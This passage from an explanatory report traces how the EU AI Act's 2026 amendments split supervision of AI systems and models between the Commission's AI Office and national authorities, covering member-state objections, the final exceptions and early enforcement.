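The Commission gained the most from the compromise. Its 2021 bill would not have let it investigate or fine AI companies, and it now had sole power to do both to the makers of the most capable models. But it had to pay for the AI Office's staff, since Spain's idea of charging providers had been dropped from the November draft. It also did not regain the chair of the Board, which it had given itself in the bill.

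National authorities would have had more control over the AI Office that Parliament proposed than over the one that was created. They would have held every vote on its management board, chosen its director and approved its budget. But Parliament's Office would have been weaker, and Parliament wanted the authorities that ran it to be independent of their governments. By placing the Office in the Commission, the governments avoided the cost of a new agency and kept their own representatives on the AI Board. However, those representatives can only advise on how the Commission supervises models.

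## How the division of powers has worked in practice

### Naming the national authorities

Member states had to name their authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. In March 2026, the Commission's list of contact points covered only eight of the 27 states, according to Marcelin, so probably no more than eight met the deadline in full. The list is a rough measure because a government may have chosen its authorities without yet telling the Commission whom to contact, and other states may have joined the list since March.

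From August 2026, chatbots had to tell users that they were talking to AI. But a year after the deadline, Denmark had not yet named a national authority to supervise such rules, so Danes had no national body to complain to, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

States have also used their freedom to organise supervision differently. Spain created a dedicated agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the EU had agreed the Act, and meant it to lead supervision. Ireland preferred to spread the work across its existing sectoral regulators. In February 2026 its government published a bill that would add a central AI Office of Ireland by August, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU Council Streamlines AI Act with Digital Omnibus While Ireland Accelerates Implementation*.

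A dedicated agency can pool scarce AI specialists but has to learn how each sector works. Sectoral regulators already know their fields, but several of them can be responsible for the same product. Austria gave an example in the Council of the EU's *(Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), a collection of comments from 21 member states. Software that identifies students biometrically and monitors them for cheating during exams comes under the rules on biometrics, education and transparency, and might also be a prohibited practice. Different authorities in the same country may supervise each of these areas.

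Some governments warned in 2022 that national authorities would be too weak, and the late appointments partly bear this out, since a state with no authority cannot investigate anyone. Lawmakers cited the delays, along with late technical standards, as a reason to amend the Act in 2026 and postpone most of the rules on high-risk systems across the EU. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Germany had suggested giving states more time to set up their supervision, or a pause before the Commission took legal action against the late ones, and Ireland asked the other governments to consider this.

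The late appointment of a national authority is weak evidence of how well it will do its job. A slow parliament or a quarrel between ministries may have caused the delay, and a government that appoints an authority on time can still leave it short of staff. Most of the high-risk rules have been postponed, so national authorities have had little chance to show whether they can enforce them.

### Systems and models from the same company

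The 2023 compromise put national authorities in charge of supervising AI systems and the Commission in charge of supervising models. This split is awkward when one company makes both. If the company's chatbot gives dangerous advice, the fault may lie in the model or in the product around it, and both supervisors might have to investigate the company to find out which.

Article 75 of the 2024 Act gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over any system whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The Act's preamble said that these systems should be supervised at EU level to avoid overlapping responsibilities. But Article 75 did not exclude the national authorities or explain how the Office would fine the provider of a system.

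National authorities also had a role when people could use a general-purpose system directly for a high-risk purpose. If the authorities had good reason to think the system broke the rules, they had to evaluate it with the AI Office and inform the AI Board.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed giving its own AI Office more power to enforce the AI Act. Its Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to simplify the Act and delay parts of it, would have given the Office sole authority over AI systems built on their provider's own model, except for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Office would also have supervised AI systems that formed part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever had made the model. The Commission would have defined the Office's enforcement powers later, in an implementing act.

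Cyprus, which held the Presidency in the first half of 2026, narrowed this in its first draft. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026), a note of 23 January explaining the draft, records that Cyprus excluded AI in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply. Cyprus also wrote the Office's investigative powers into the Act itself, so governments could negotiate them immediately instead of waiting for a committee vote on the Commission's text.

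A second draft, prepared for a meeting on 18 February, widened the AI Office's competence to cover cases where two companies in the same group made the model and the system. It also required the Office to notify national authorities before restricting a system on their markets. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* describes the draft as giving the Commission slightly less flexibility than the first.

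### What the member states said

Several of the 21 states that commented on the February draft objected to the AI Office's exclusive competence.

Austria went furthest, declaring its "strong opposition" to a rule that overrode national supervision structures. Whoever supervises AI used by police, asylum authorities or courts learns a great deal about how those bodies work and what data they hold, so Austria argued that the supervisor had to be independent. It said an EU authority could not do the job if it "cannot by any stretch be construed to be independent from political functions". Austria also wanted national authorities to keep enforcing the Act's prohibitions.

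Estonia said the draft's compatibility with the limits on EU powers was "legally questionable" and wanted the Office to act only in cross-border cases. Poland saw technical and organisational advantages in central supervision, but warned of "a de facto transfer of most supervisory functions" to the EU if a few companies came to dominate the market for models. It also feared that the Commission would gain access to sensitive data held by public bodies.

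Ireland urged caution until the EU could judge whether the similar division of powers under the Digital Services Act had worked. For large platforms, it suggested that the AI Office step in only if the authority in the company's home state had not acted. Ireland had an interest in this because several of the largest technology companies have their main EU base there.

The Netherlands objected that "a regulatory gap may emerge" if the AI Office had sole competence and chose not to pursue a case. Under the Council's 2022 design, if one authority did not act, 26 others could still investigate, a safeguard that exclusive competence removes. The Dutch also doubted that the Office would always know enough about the sector concerned, and expected its workload to grow as smaller organisations learned to build general-purpose models.

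Other governments were more willing to centralise enforcement. Germany supported having the AI Office supervise AI systems on very large platforms and those made by providers of models with systemic risk, unless they were part of regulated products. It recognised that this could relieve national authorities of some work. But it opposed centralising further where established supervisors would lose their role, above all in finance. It also thought it arbitrary to choose a supervisor based on who had developed the model when the risk came from the system.

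Spain, which had brokered the 2023 compromise, did not object to the Office's exclusive competence. It worried that the Commission could undermine its own independence by both certifying some high-risk systems before sale and policing them afterwards. Sweden backed extending the Office's competence to users in the same group as the provider, but wanted national authorities to be able to refuse requests for help that would seriously disrupt their own work. France reserved its position on the whole article.

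Even so, the Council settled its position quickly. MLex's *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026) reports that the member states' ambassadors endorsed it on 13 March. In 2022, by contrast, ministers had adopted the general approach. The Council and Parliament reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. By then the text listed exceptions for law enforcement, border management, judicial authorities and financial institutions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*.

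### The final text and its exceptions

The EU published the law on 24 July 2026, and the AI Office's new competence applied from 2 August. Under the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), the Office alone supervises systems built on a model from the same company or group. National authorities keep four kinds of system:

- AI related to products covered by EU product laws, such as medical devices and toys;
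- AI in critical infrastructure;
- AI systems "provided by" police forces, border authorities and financial institutions, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)";
- AI used in the administration of justice.

The third exception depends on who provides the system, while the exceptions for critical infrastructure and justice depend on what the system is for. A police force that trains its own model and builds a system on it stays under national supervision, which meets one of Austria's concerns. But if the police buy a finished system from the company that made the model, the AI Office supervises that company.

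The wording is also clumsy and leaves room for argument about which exceptions the condition limits. Article 74(6) concerns only financial supervision, so if the condition covered all three groups, the exception for police and border authorities would almost never apply. It therefore makes more sense to read the condition as limiting only the exception for financial institutions.

The AI Office also supervises AI on very large platforms and search engines, and none of the four exceptions applies there. In both categories, the Office supervises the provider, and it supervises users only if they are the provider or belong to the same group. National authorities remain responsible for all other users.

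The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), the final text, includes some of the states' other requests. Slovakia had wanted national authorities to be able to raise concerns on their own initiative. They can now send the AI Office a reasoned request to look into a suspected breach, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why. This only partly closes the gap that the Netherlands had pointed to, because the national authority cannot take over a case that the Office declines.

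Portugal had asked how national authorities would learn of serious incidents if providers reported them only to the AI Office. The Office must now promptly pass this information on, but only to the authority in the state where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the incident happened. Spain's concern about independence led to a partial fix. The Commission remains responsible for certifying these systems but must have independent certification bodies do the testing.

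Ireland did not get priority for the home state's authority, Estonia did not get a limit to cross-border cases, and Sweden did not get a right for national authorities to refuse to help the Office. However, the national authority must assist the Office when it needs access to a public body's data or AI system, so the Office cannot simply bypass national supervisors in the way Poland and the Netherlands had feared.

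The AI Office also gained the means to enforce its decisions. It can inspect a company's premises, order changes, impose fines and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge can check that it is not arbitrary or excessive but cannot question whether it is necessary. The Office can also recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules. This partly fulfils Spain's 2023 idea of making providers pay for supervision, but the Office receives the money only after it has done the work.

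### One model in three settings

Suppose a company offers a chatbot built on its own model. A Portuguese bank uses the same model to score loan applicants, and a Portuguese police force uses it to assess the reliability of evidence. The bank and the police force can each build their own tool on the model or buy a finished one from the company. The table shows who supervises each tool.

| Tool | 2022 general approach | 2024 Act | 2026 amendments |
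|---|---|---|---|
| The company's chatbot | National market surveillance authority | AI Office, though Article 75 does not exclude national authorities | AI Office alone |
| Credit scoring, built by the bank | National financial supervisor | National financial supervisor | National financial supervisor |
| Credit scoring, bought from the company | National financial supervisor | AI Office and financial supervisor overlap | AI Office for the company, financial supervisor for the bank |
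| Evidence tool, built by the police | National body chosen for policing | National body chosen for policing | National body chosen for policing |
| Evidence tool, bought from the company | National body chosen for policing | AI Office and national body overlap | AI Office for the company, national body for the police |

In every row of the table, the Commission has supervised the model itself since the 2024 Act. The table is based on the assumption that Portugal keeps its financial supervisor, the default choice, for AI at banks.

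The amendments settle who supervises the chatbot, but they divide supervision of the two purchased tools. If the bank's credit scores discriminate against women, the cause may be the company's design or the data the bank fed into the tool. The AI Office can order the company to fix the design, and the Portuguese financial supervisor can act against the bank, but neither can deal with both. If the bank had built the same tool itself, the financial supervisor would have handled everything except any fault in the model.

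So two tools that do the same job and pose the same risk can have different supervisors, as Germany had warned. A practical benefit of the arrangement is that a company selling one tool to banks in 20 states deals with a single authority for its own duties. For the bank and the police, most of this will matter only from December 2027, when the high-risk rules begin to apply.

### Enforcement since August 2026

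The Commission took the first reported enforcement step, which concerned models. On 1 September 2026, it sent more than 30 AI companies requests for information about safety, security and copyright, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The article appeared on a small news site, so the figure deserves some caution. A request for information is an early step, well short of finding that a company has broken the law, and these requests did not test the Office's new powers over AI systems.

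The Commission also has a capacity problem. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect. By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The amended Act entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, but sets no minimum number of staff. In 2022, the Council had also used "adequate" to describe the funding that member states had to give their own authorities.

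Both the AI Office and national authorities will have to enforce a new prohibition before the high-risk rules apply. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems designed to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards. If a company builds an image generator on its own model, the AI Office has to enforce the ban against it. If the company uses another firm's model, national authorities normally enforce the ban, and a state that has not yet named an authority must rely on other member states to act first.
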